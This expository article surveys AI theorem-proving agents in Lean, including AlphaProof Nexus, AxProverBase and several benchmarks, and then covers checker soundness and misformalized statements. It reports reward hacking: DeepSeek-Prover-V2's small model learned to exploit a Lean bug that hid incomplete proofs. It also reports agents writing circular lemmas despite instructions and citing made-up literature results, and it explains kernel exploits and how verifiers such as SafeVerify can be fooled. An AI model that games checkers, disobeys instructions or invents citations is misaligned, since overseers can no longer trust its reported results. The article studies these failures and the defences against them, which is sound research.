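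theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

A contains the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B contains those that do so in base 4. Add every member of A to every member of B. The question, open since 1996, is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N for every large N. The agent replaces `default` with `True` or `False` and then has to prove that its answer is right. (The answer is `False`.)

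A value region can hold more than a yes-or-no answer. For one problem about an optimization algorithm, the researchers left the algorithm's schedule of parameters editable. The agent found a new schedule and proved that it makes the algorithm's error shrink in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The agent therefore chose part of the theorem it proved, which a proof-emitting oracle may not do.

### Four agents

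The basic agent, A, runs several independent copies of one loop:

1. The model reads the file, reasons in ordinary language and edits the text inside the markers.
2. Lean compiles the file after every edit, and the model sees any error message.
3. When the model ends the session, a program called SafeVerify checks that the original theorem is still there and that the proof uses no forbidden axioms.
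4. If the file passes and contains no `sorry`, the agent has finished. If a `sorry` remains, the model writes a comment about what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file. If the check fails, the agent returns to the previous version.

The comments matter because a new session has no memory of the last one, so anything worth keeping has to go into the file.

Agent B can also call AlphaProof to fill a gap. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message, and a disproof is useful because it shows that the plan contains a false claim. In one session on Problem 125, the model outlined a proof and AlphaProof proved all but one of its claims. The model treated the remaining claim as too big and broke it into three lemmas about places where a power of 3 comes close to a power of 4. It then called AlphaProof again, and AlphaProof proved everything.

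Agent C leaves out AlphaProof, but the copies save their unfinished proofs, called sketches, in a shared database. Each new session builds on a sketch from it. Agent D, the full version, has both the database and AlphaProof.

### Rating unfinished proofs

The database works like an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the best, so it needs a way to rank them. Lean's verdict can't rank unfinished proofs, since they all get 0. Counting the remaining gaps would also be misleading, because a sketch with one gap may be further from finished than a sketch with five routine gaps if that one gap contains the whole problem.

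Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and novel they were. A statistical model turns the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess:

Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ,

where λ is the estimated strength of a sketch. A sketch of strength λ₁ should rank above one of strength λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so the stronger sketch should rank higher 10 times out of 11. The rater never has to say how far any sketch is from a complete proof, which is something nobody knows for an open problem.

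The search adds a bonus for rarely used sketches when it picks the next one, much as AlphaProof does with tactics. The ratings only guide the search, and a finished proof must still pass Lean's check.

### What the full agent solved

In early 2026, the researchers ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. They stopped a search if 3,000 sessions produced no proof. D solved 9 problems, or 2.5 percent, and experts confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions.

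The nine results belong to seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each. Two of the nine results concern variants of the listed problems, including one variant that Erdős never posed.

The two parts of Problem 12 that D solved had been open for 56 years. They ask how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. D built its set from widely separated blocks, each with its own odd prime. That prime divides every number in its block, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by it. If at least one of the larger numbers b and c is in a later block than a, then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime of a's block, so a cannot divide b + c. If all three numbers are in the same block, they lie within about 10 percent of one another, and the only multiple of a that b + c could equal is 2a. That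 would put a halfway between b and c, and D chose the numbers in each block so that this never happens.

The argument is clever, but the questions were probably easier than 56 years without an answer would suggest. After the solution became public, it turned out that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both.

D also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), or about 9 percent. The rate was higher partly because the researchers had Gemini pick 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, looking for ones that were interesting, not famous, and suitable for automatic proof. Gemini also wrote the formal statements. As a precaution, D first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence, and people reviewed the results afterwards.

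Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the 344 failures. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure could well be higher, since an unsuccessful search runs until it reaches its limit.

### The simple agent catches up

Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent, which had no AlphaProof and no shared database, solved all nine.

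The main cost comparison covers six of the nine problems. On two of the hardest, Problems 125 and 138, D was two to five times cheaper than the agents without a database. On the other four, it cost about twice as much. These figures exclude AlphaProof's computing time, about $60 per problem, but including it would not change the overall result.

AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine, with about 64 TPU hours for each. The researchers ran it below full strength, using only its tree search without the test-time training it had used to solve the Olympiad problems. Agent A also solved nothing when it ran on smaller Gemini models, even when one of them had AlphaProof as a tool. The strength of the general model seems to have mattered more than anything built around it.

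The nine problems were chosen because D had solved them, which favors D. If two equally good agents each solved a different nine of 18 problems, the second would score zero on a test made of the first agent's nine. Agent A still solved all nine, so D's extra machinery was unnecessary for these problems, at least when A had 100 attempts at each. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the other 344 problems A would have solved, so it can't establish which agent is better at finding solvable problems in a long list.

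The researchers had chosen D because, when they planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems. They attribute A's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. The agent in *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It proved the same nine problems using Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a specialized prover, web search or reference proofs. However, LEAP adds components of its own, including a shared record of lemmas that different proof plans can reuse.

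### Where the searches got stuck

When D failed, its best-rated sketches often had the same flaw. They moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. In the simplest case, with P standing for the hard claim, such a sketch amounts to this:

```
lemma key_step (n : ℕ) : P n := by sorry
theorem target (n : ℕ) : P n := key_step n
```

Lean compiles this file with a warning about the `sorry`, and the proof of `target` is correct if `key_step` is true, but the problem is no easier than before. The researchers explicitly told the model not to do this, but it continued to do so.

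Other sketches left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result from the mathematical literature. People who checked these lemmas found that the model had made the results up. A busy reader might accept such a confident citation in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean the gap remains until someone proves the lemma.

These sketches received the highest ratings even though they left out the central idea of the proof, which the raters' instructions prohibited. A language model's rating of a proof can be wrong in the same way as a human's, and here the ratings probably sent some of the search in the wrong direction. They couldn't produce a false proof, because the final check doesn't use them.

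A reviewer model can still help. LEAP uses one to reject lemmas that make no progress, such as a lemma that unfolds a definition only for the next lemma to fold it back. LEAP solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition within two attempts with the reviewer, but failed eight times without it. Kung and colleagues ran this test on only one problem.

### How little machinery is enough?

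Three months before the Nexus paper, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* examined which parts of such a loop account for its performance. Its agent, AxProverBase, has a language model propose a proof, compiles it, and returns any errors to the model, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. If the proof compiles, a second model looks for cheating that the automatic checks might have missed.

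The researchers added one part at a time and tested each version on 100 random PutnamBench problems, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Without feedback, the model solved only around 5 percent of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Returning Lean's errors to the model helped most, followed by adding memory. Memory worked best when the model kept its own short notes. With these notes, it proved 7 percent more theorems than when it was shown its last five attempts, at a 20 percent lower cost. Searching Mathlib and the web helped less.

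The finished agent solved 54.7 percent of PutnamBench in a single run, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved about 13 percent with 184 attempts per problem. The difference was even larger in more advanced mathematics. FATE-H and FATE-X are sets of algebra problems, and FATE-X goes beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams. LeanCat covers category theory, an abstract study of mathematical structures. Attempt counts are in parentheses where *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reports them.

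| System | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 3.0% (64) | 0% (64) | 9.0% (32) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2.0% (64) | 0% (64) | 5.0% (32) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 80.0% | 33.0% | – |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% (1) | 24.0% (1) | 59.0% (1) |

AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures. It could also search the web for proof strategies, so its PutnamBench score may partly measure how well it translates published solutions into Lean.

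With the same loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, which repeatedly tried to load parts of older versions of Lean and Mathlib. Such mistakes caused 56 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors but only about 1 percent of the Claude models' errors. A specialized prover has a similar problem whenever Lean changes after its training, and it then needs retraining.

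### What special training still buys

The open provers are best suited to competition problems. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on work closer to everyday use, with 1,000 gaps that people had left in real Lean projects. With 32 attempts at each gap, Goedel-Prover-V2 filled 11.3 percent and Gemini 3 Flash filled 20.5 percent. When Gemini was given Lean's errors, it filled 27.9 percent with only 16 attempts. The test was somewhat unfair to the specialists, which had been trained on an older version of Lean and to prove whole theorems. No system filled every gap that the others could. All of them together filled 35.7 percent, and Lean's ordinary automatic tactics filled a few that no language model did.

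General models also seem better at using the feedback. Kung and colleagues compared 128 independent attempts with a single attempt followed by up to 20 corrections, on 30 Olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20 percent of the problems with independent attempts and 36.6 percent with corrections, while Goedel-Prover-V2 dropped from 10 to 6.6 percent. Goedel's drop is only one problem, so the safest reading is that corrections didn't help it here.

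A general model can also work out the mathematics before writing any Lean. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, to Lean and solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Their agent solved four problems without a separate tool for writing informal proofs and 11 with it. It solved the last problem after passing the key lemma to a helper that had a fresh context and a hint from GPT-5.2. The budget was about $50 for most problems but about $1,000 for that one.

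The strongest case for special training is Seed-Prover 1.5, which beats AxProverBase on both algebra sets in the table, though it also used far more computing power, which may account for part of the lead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, including proving a theorem from an informal sketch or from a summary of failed attempts. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) combines the two approaches by pairing a general model such as GPT-5 with a specialist such as DeepSeek-Prover. The general model copes better with the definitions in a long project, while the specialist makes fewer mistakes in Lean itself.

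By late 2026, a new benchmark could leave out specialized provers. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine general models 341 theorems from advanced textbooks and courses, along with the informal proofs. The models had to write the missing definitions and lemmas themselves, with a limit of $200 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks, and both comparator and the independent checker nanoda confirmed the results.

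These models still depend heavily on Lean. On the 230 tasks with a single gap, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 with its tools but only 6 when it had to answer in one go. In a test with 72 tasks, removing the Mathlib search tool made no difference to Sol's results, but removing every way of running Lean cut the number of tasks it solved from 43 or 44 to 4.

### A different job for the checker

AlphaProof gained most of its proving ability from training on Lean's check results. Nexus uses Lean's results only as feedback and as a filter. A trick that exploits a loophole in the checker could carry over between sessions in the file's comments, but the network won't learn it unless someone later uses the transcripts for training.

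A model without dedicated prover training may still have practiced proofs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the previous model for its training data. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists theorem-proving data among the material that the model's reinforcement learning can use, but doesn't specify whether the proofs were in Lean. A small part of a general model's much larger training run may now provide some of the skill that AlphaProof got from a dedicated run.

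The rest of that training included web pages, program code, images, data from users of Google's products, and human judgments of the model's answers. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice tried to keep her AI from learning that humans exist. The models that now write the proofs were trained on a large part of what humans have written, and Lean does not affect what they learned from it.

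## Soundness: when the checker accepts something that is not a proof

Every prover described so far relies on Lean to reject bad proofs. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's users normally apply the word "sound" to the kernel alone. In a May 2025 forum discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), the researcher Jason Rute called a fault in Lean outside the kernel a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning and concerns the kernel.

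In training, however, the reward depends on more than the kernel. The elaborator runs before it, and after it another program reads Lean's messages and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Something that isn't a proof can get full reward because of an unwanted axiom or placeholder, a fault in the software around the kernel, or a fault in the kernel itself. The first two can happen even if the kernel is correct.

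### Axioms and placeholders

The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so it will correctly accept a worthless proof that relies on a bad axiom. The automatic checks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek published for testing provers. If a problem's file declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, a prover can solve the problem by citing that axiom.

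Placeholders cause similar trouble. A benchmark problem usually ends in `sorry`, and Lean then adds the unproved statement to its environment, the collection of everything later code may cite. A later theorem can use the statement as if it were proved. Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword records a statement without making it citable.

Some axioms expose proofs to faults in other software. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by compiling and running a program and trusting its answer, so Lean's compiler must also be correct. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, a pseudonymous Lean user, reports that 11 of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions use this tactic. At least one of these uses looks harmless, since it only counts the members of a small set.

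Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean between the compiled version and the logical definition of a function that extracts part of a string. The security company found it while testing an AI code reviewer. In an extreme case, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same string was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks beside the result.

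The fault was outside the kernel and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. `#print axioms` revealed the trick by listing the three standard axioms and a fourth for the compiled calculation.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the vanishing theorem

The best-documented fault in the software around the kernel was discovered because a prover had been using it. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of their prover had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. In these solutions, the smaller model often used functions for the sizes of sets, which the larger model didn't use. They described this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two examples.

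A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that the examples proved almost nothing. Both relied on `apply?`, a tactic that helps people who are still writing a proof by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and printing suggestions. If no lemma finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with a placeholder so the person can continue, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete.

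In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, that warning could disappear. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) traced the problem to the `apply?` tactic. Lean has a special placeholder for places where it has already reported an error, and it hides later messages that involve this placeholder so that one mistake doesn't produce many messages. The `apply?` tactic used the placeholder without reporting anything first. If the proof also contained a particular kind of type error, Lean hid that message too and abandoned the theorem without sending the proof to the kernel. Lean then reported no errors or warnings for the file, even though the theorem had not been added.

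Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, said that its checking program relied on Lean's messages and that the new version should have used the same method. Such a program accepts a proof attempt whenever Lean reports no problem.

DeepSeek has not published logs that show when the model learned the trick, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Xin had never seen `apply?` in proofs from the previous version. In the example Zhu examined, the functions for set sizes had no mathematical purpose, but they caused exactly the type error needed to hide the warning. Zhu first attributed the combination to coincidence but later withdrew that explanation.

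The small model learned both by imitating accepted proofs and by reinforcement learning, and either method would have reinforced its use of the bug. According to Rute and GasStationManager, a July 2025 revision of the paper acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

The effect on the main scores was small. Lean users re-checked DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F proofs and found one that used the trick. Lean had accepted an invalid proof, but the theorem itself is true because it follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The revised paper says that the large model didn't use the trick, but it also lowers that model's miniF2F count by one, which suggests that the large model produced the invalid proof. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 solutions with a stricter tool, and all passed.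 The total later fell to 47 because two of the formal statements were wrong.

Sources disagree about which versions of Lean had the fault because they refer to different fixes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* says all versions before 4.20.0, while the Lean developer Kim Morrison, writing in Zhu's thread, gives 4.12.0 as the last one. The exploit that DeepSeek's model used worked up to 4.12.0. From 4.13.0 onward, Lean continued past the type error, added the theorem to its environment and printed the usual warning. Zhu then found a related way to make the messages vanish that still worked in the version current in May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed that one in 4.20.0-rc3, a test release.

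### Faults in the kernel

A kernel fault is more serious, because every tool that relies on the kernel inherits it. Proof assistants other than Lean have also had kernel faults. In March 2026, people working with Anthropic's Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs.

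Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that let a hostile program make the kernel accept any theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The fix was released on July 22.

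Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. It has been open for almost a century. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted it.

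Leonardo de Moura explains how this happened in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data type definitions, so a badly formed expression could pass unnoticed. Lean's elaborator would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug on July 28.

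The two checkers had failed for different reasons. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated bug that let an expression in the file through. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

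*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 post about a bet on Lean's reliability, says that Kumar cheekily used the false proof to help launch a company whose own proof checker has been formally verified. The proof wasn't meant to fool anyone for long, and anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat.

The bug was old, however. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities, lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected. A closer look at the kernel also revealed more faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five fixes for soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and a sixth for a possible bug.

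### Why optimization makes rare flaws matter

A mathematician could use Lean for years without running into any of these faults. The Collatz bug, for example, required sending a strange definition directly to the kernel, which mathematicians have no reason to do in an ordinary proof. A prover in training is more likely to run into such faults because it makes an enormous number of attempts, some of them very strange.

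Suppose a prover finds a valid proof of a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts it writes an invalid proof that the checker accepts. In 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept about one valid proof and ten invalid ones. About 91 percent of the accepted attempts are therefore invalid, even though the checker rejects 99.9 percent of the invalid attempts.

If true proofs occur at rate t and false acceptances at rate f, false acceptances make up a fraction f/(f + t) of accepted attempts. The table shows how this fraction depends on the difficulty of the theorem.

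| True proofs | False share if false acceptances occur once in 1,000 | False share if they occur once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Making false acceptances a thousand times rarer solves the problem for moderately hard theorems, but not for harder ones. If a statement is false or too hard for the prover, every accepted attempt is a false acceptance. Training sets of machine-translated problems contain both false statements and statements too hard for the prover.

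These rates also change during training. In expert iteration, ten of every eleven new examples in the 91 percent case would exploit the flaw. GRPO gives an accepted attempt the largest advantage when it is the only one accepted in its group. DeepSeek sampled 32 attempts per theorem during reinforcement learning, so if Lean accepted just one, that attempt received an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, whether or not it was a real proof.

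A model can also learn a trick faster than a good proof idea. An argument about prime numbers helps with other theorems about prime numbers, but a trick that hides missing proofs may work on any theorem, so rewards from unrelated problems all reinforce it.

Even a very rarely triggered flaw can start this process. Each round of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning included 8,192 attempts at 256 theorems. A prover that triggered a flaw once in a million attempts would do so about once every 122 rounds, and each reward would make the next occurrence more likely.

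DeepSeek's results fit this account only partly. Rute pointed out that if the trick could close any goal, the model should have used it far more often. Leni Aniva, who develops software that connects AI systems to Lean, replied that the developers probably hadn't trained the model long enough for it to settle on one kind of answer. Problem difficulty may also have mattered. The trick appeared in one of 439 miniF2F solutions but in several of the small model's 23 solutions to PutnamBench, where true proofs were much harder to find. The formula predicts this difference, although the comparison probably mixes two different models.

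### What each defence catches

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) considers which common checks would have caught DeepSeek's exploit. Recompiling the file would have missed it, because Lean 4.9.0 compiled the file without reporting any problem. lean4checker, a tool that sends compiled theorems through the kernel again, would also have missed it, because the compiled file did not contain the theorem.

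An axiom audit with `#print axioms` would have caught it, though not in the intended way, because the command would have returned an error that the theorem didn't exist instead of listing the placeholder's axiom.

Axiom audits have failed in other cases. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for some theorems that depended on `sorry`. Lean did print an error when it compiled those theorems, so recompiling and auditing together would have caught both problems. Neither check helps when the kernel is wrong. According to Lutra Security, the Collatz bug allowed a proof of `False` without any axioms.

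AlphaProof Nexus checks finished proofs with SafeVerify, a program by GasStationManager. SafeVerify runs the proof through the kernel again, compares the theorem with a separate reference file, and audits the axioms. It rejected DeepSeek's bad miniF2F proof because the theorem was missing. It also rejected a test file that redefined the square-root symbol to make "√2 = 2" true, because the statement no longer matched the original.

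SafeVerify relies on Lean's own kernel, though, and in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), Hanson presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted. SafeVerify can also need a lot of memory. One valid DeepSeek proof required almost 18 gigabytes, and GasStationManager had to move to a larger machine to check it. A training run with a lower memory limit would have given that proof a reward of 0.

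A Lean file can run programs while Lean compiles it, so a hostile file could interfere with the process that checks it. Comparator therefore compiles the file in a sandbox and checks only what it exports from there, which contains nothing executable.

This is why Hulin's bug didn't affect comparator. The Collatz bug did, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states, because exporting a badly formed expression doesn't fix it. Of the five soundness bugs listed for Lean 4.33.0, two could get past comparator when it used only Lean's kernel.

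It is less clear whether comparator would have rejected DeepSeek's exploit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the `apply?` bug as an example of a problem that comparator doesn't address. But comparator has to find the stated theorem in the exported file, so it should reject an attempt whose theorem is missing from that file, as SafeVerify did.

### More than one kernel

An independent kernel can catch a bug in Lean's kernel. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad attempt in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad attempt in a million will pass both.

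The Collatz case shows why this estimate can be too optimistic. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the kernel, so running both would give no extra protection against that bug. The bug in nanoda was unrelated, but a single file exploited both it and the kernel bug. A training run that rewards attempts for passing two checkers also rewards any invalid proof that both accept.

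The postmortem still defends independent checking, arguing that the false proof needed two distinct bugs and that nanoda's developer had already fixed one of them. Users who had updated nanoda would have caught the false proof. After the incident, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent kernels and more testing. In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) announced stricter kernel rules for data type definitions.

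Lean4lean's developers also want to prove that a kernel is correct. A proof would give stronger protection than comparing several programs that might share a mistake. However, nested data types, the kind involved in the Collatz bug, are among the last parts they have to formalize.

### Looking for cheating during training

Developers can also watch for signs that a prover has found a flaw. GasStationManager suggests adding known false statements to the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, something is wrong. Another version of the test includes both a statement and its negation, and raises an alarm if the prover proves both.

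Rute doubted that a language model would seriously attempt an obviously false theorem, so the traps would have to look plausible. GasStationManager was also concerned that if developers discard every version of the model that falls into a trap, they may select for models that cheat only on other theorems.

A second language model could also read the accepted proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's bad miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the `apply?` line as a gap. But both also rejected a valid proof about numbers with exactly three divisors, because they had trouble following its tactics. The test used 2025 models and only two proofs, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do. Still, because a reader model can reject a valid proof, its objection should lead to another check rather than an automatic loss of reward for the prover.

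### Repairing the checker and repairing the prover

Lean's developers tend to fix these problems quickly. They had a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Gopinathan reported it. They fixed part of the Trail of Bits bug in about three hours and the rest within five days. People can then recheck old proofs with the repaired software.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas, on whether this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

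Thomas, who writes extensions for Lean, expects AI systems to find more bugs and exploit them, but he is betting that people will catch the exploits in time. Investigators can safely load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel is likely to show up in some other test. For instance, the bad definition in the Collatz file causes an error when written as ordinary Lean code. Max, who has a background in cybersecurity, thinks sufficiently capable models will hide their exploits too well for a quick human review to find.

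Thomas has a good case for published theorems, because a false proof stays available for inspection and people can withdraw the result if it fails a later check. This is roughly what happened with DeepSeek, where outsiders found the bad proofs within days of the release. Re-checking takes some work, though. When one user moved DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions to Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because theorem names had changed. Saving the exported proof terms along with the scripts would avoid running old tactics in new versions of Lean.

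Quick fixes help much less with training. Lean's developers took an hour to fix the bug after Gopinathan reported it, but Kumar had published the file three days before the report. As GasStationManager observes, training rewards a model for breaking the checker, and nobody is notified when it does. DeepSeek's exploit had already stopped working in Lean 4.13.0, but DeepSeek was still using 4.9.0.

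By the time someone notices the checker's mistake, training has already changed the network's parameters. Re-checking saved attempts can show which rewards were mistaken, but it can't undo their effects. Developers could return to an earlier copy of the network and repeat the training, which would be expensive. They could also repair the checker and continue training. This would stop rewarding that trick, but it might not remove a more general tendency to look for loopholes.

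Max and Thomas both worry that a model trained to get past the Lean kernel and a lab's monitoring could probably deceive people too. There is no public case of a training run finding a kernel bug. People found the known bugs by looking for them, often with help from AI. However, Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported to Lean's developers this way or found some through reward hacking.

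GasStationManager therefore recommends using the safest available checker from the start of training, even if it is slower. Rute proposes a faster approach that uses a fast checker for most rewards and periodically re-checks accepted proofs with a stricter one. If 1 percent of accepted attempts are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The developers could then stop the run before the exploit spreads, if the stricter checker doesn't have the same flaw.

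## Faithfulness: when the proved statement is not the intended one

Even a checker with no bugs can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its author intended, and researchers call an unfaithful one a misformalization. The kernel's input does not include the author's intended meaning, so no improvement to the kernel would let it detect a mismatch. Writing that meaning in Lean would only produce a second formal statement, which a person would then have to check for faithfulness.

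### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The formal statement looks right and compiles in Lean, but it is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. The statement needs the extra assumption that a, b and c are positive.

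Compiling a statement confirms only that it is well-formed. The mistake here could not have led to a false announcement, because it made the statement false, and Lean accepts no proof of a false statement. A prover that tried the negation would prove it almost immediately. Other mistakes are harder to notice.

### Four kinds of mistake

A statement can be false for less visible reasons. In a 1991 olympiad problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is colored red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version, which *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reproduces, did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be in the same place, which would give only one red point.

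A statement can also be trivially true because its assumptions contradict each other. Another olympiad problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formalizer expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word. No word satisfies the assumption, so a prover can finish the proof in a line or two without solving the intended problem.

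Sometimes the proved statement is true and worth proving but is not the intended one. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions coincide. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers found a candidate counterexample to the intended version numerically, and the agent proved that it works.

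In the most awkward cases, the statement reads correctly but a definition it relies on is wrong. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about sums of random steps, such as a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. The formal definitions required the result of each bet to be known before the gambler made it. If a bet is fair given everything known so far, and its result is already known, that result must be zero. The theorem therefore covered only gamblers who never win or lose anything. A later version of the project corrected the timing.

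### Ambiguous questions

Sometimes the formalizer translates the wording correctly, but the wording itself doesn't capture the intended problem. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, 125 and the first part of 741, were originally stated in terms of the "density" of a set of whole numbers. Density is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. This share approaches one half for the even numbers, but for the numbers with an odd number of digits it keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

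The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the value that its share of the numbers up to N settles to as N grows, if there is one. The lower and upper densities are the lowest and highest levels that the share keeps coming back to. The numbers with an odd number of digits have positive lower and upper densities but no natural density, so whether they "have positive density" depends on which density the author meant. In its first proofs, the agent took "density" to mean natural density. These proofs led to corrected questions, which use lower density in Problem 125 and upper density in Problem 741, and the agent solved those too.

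*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) sorts misformalizations by where the mistake enters. In some, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and only the translation is wrong. In others, the informal statement is accurate but leaves out details that experts take for granted. In the rest, the informal statement is not what its author intended. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection, which supplied the Erdős statements, have fixed 291 misformalizations, at least 83 percent of which were translation mistakes.

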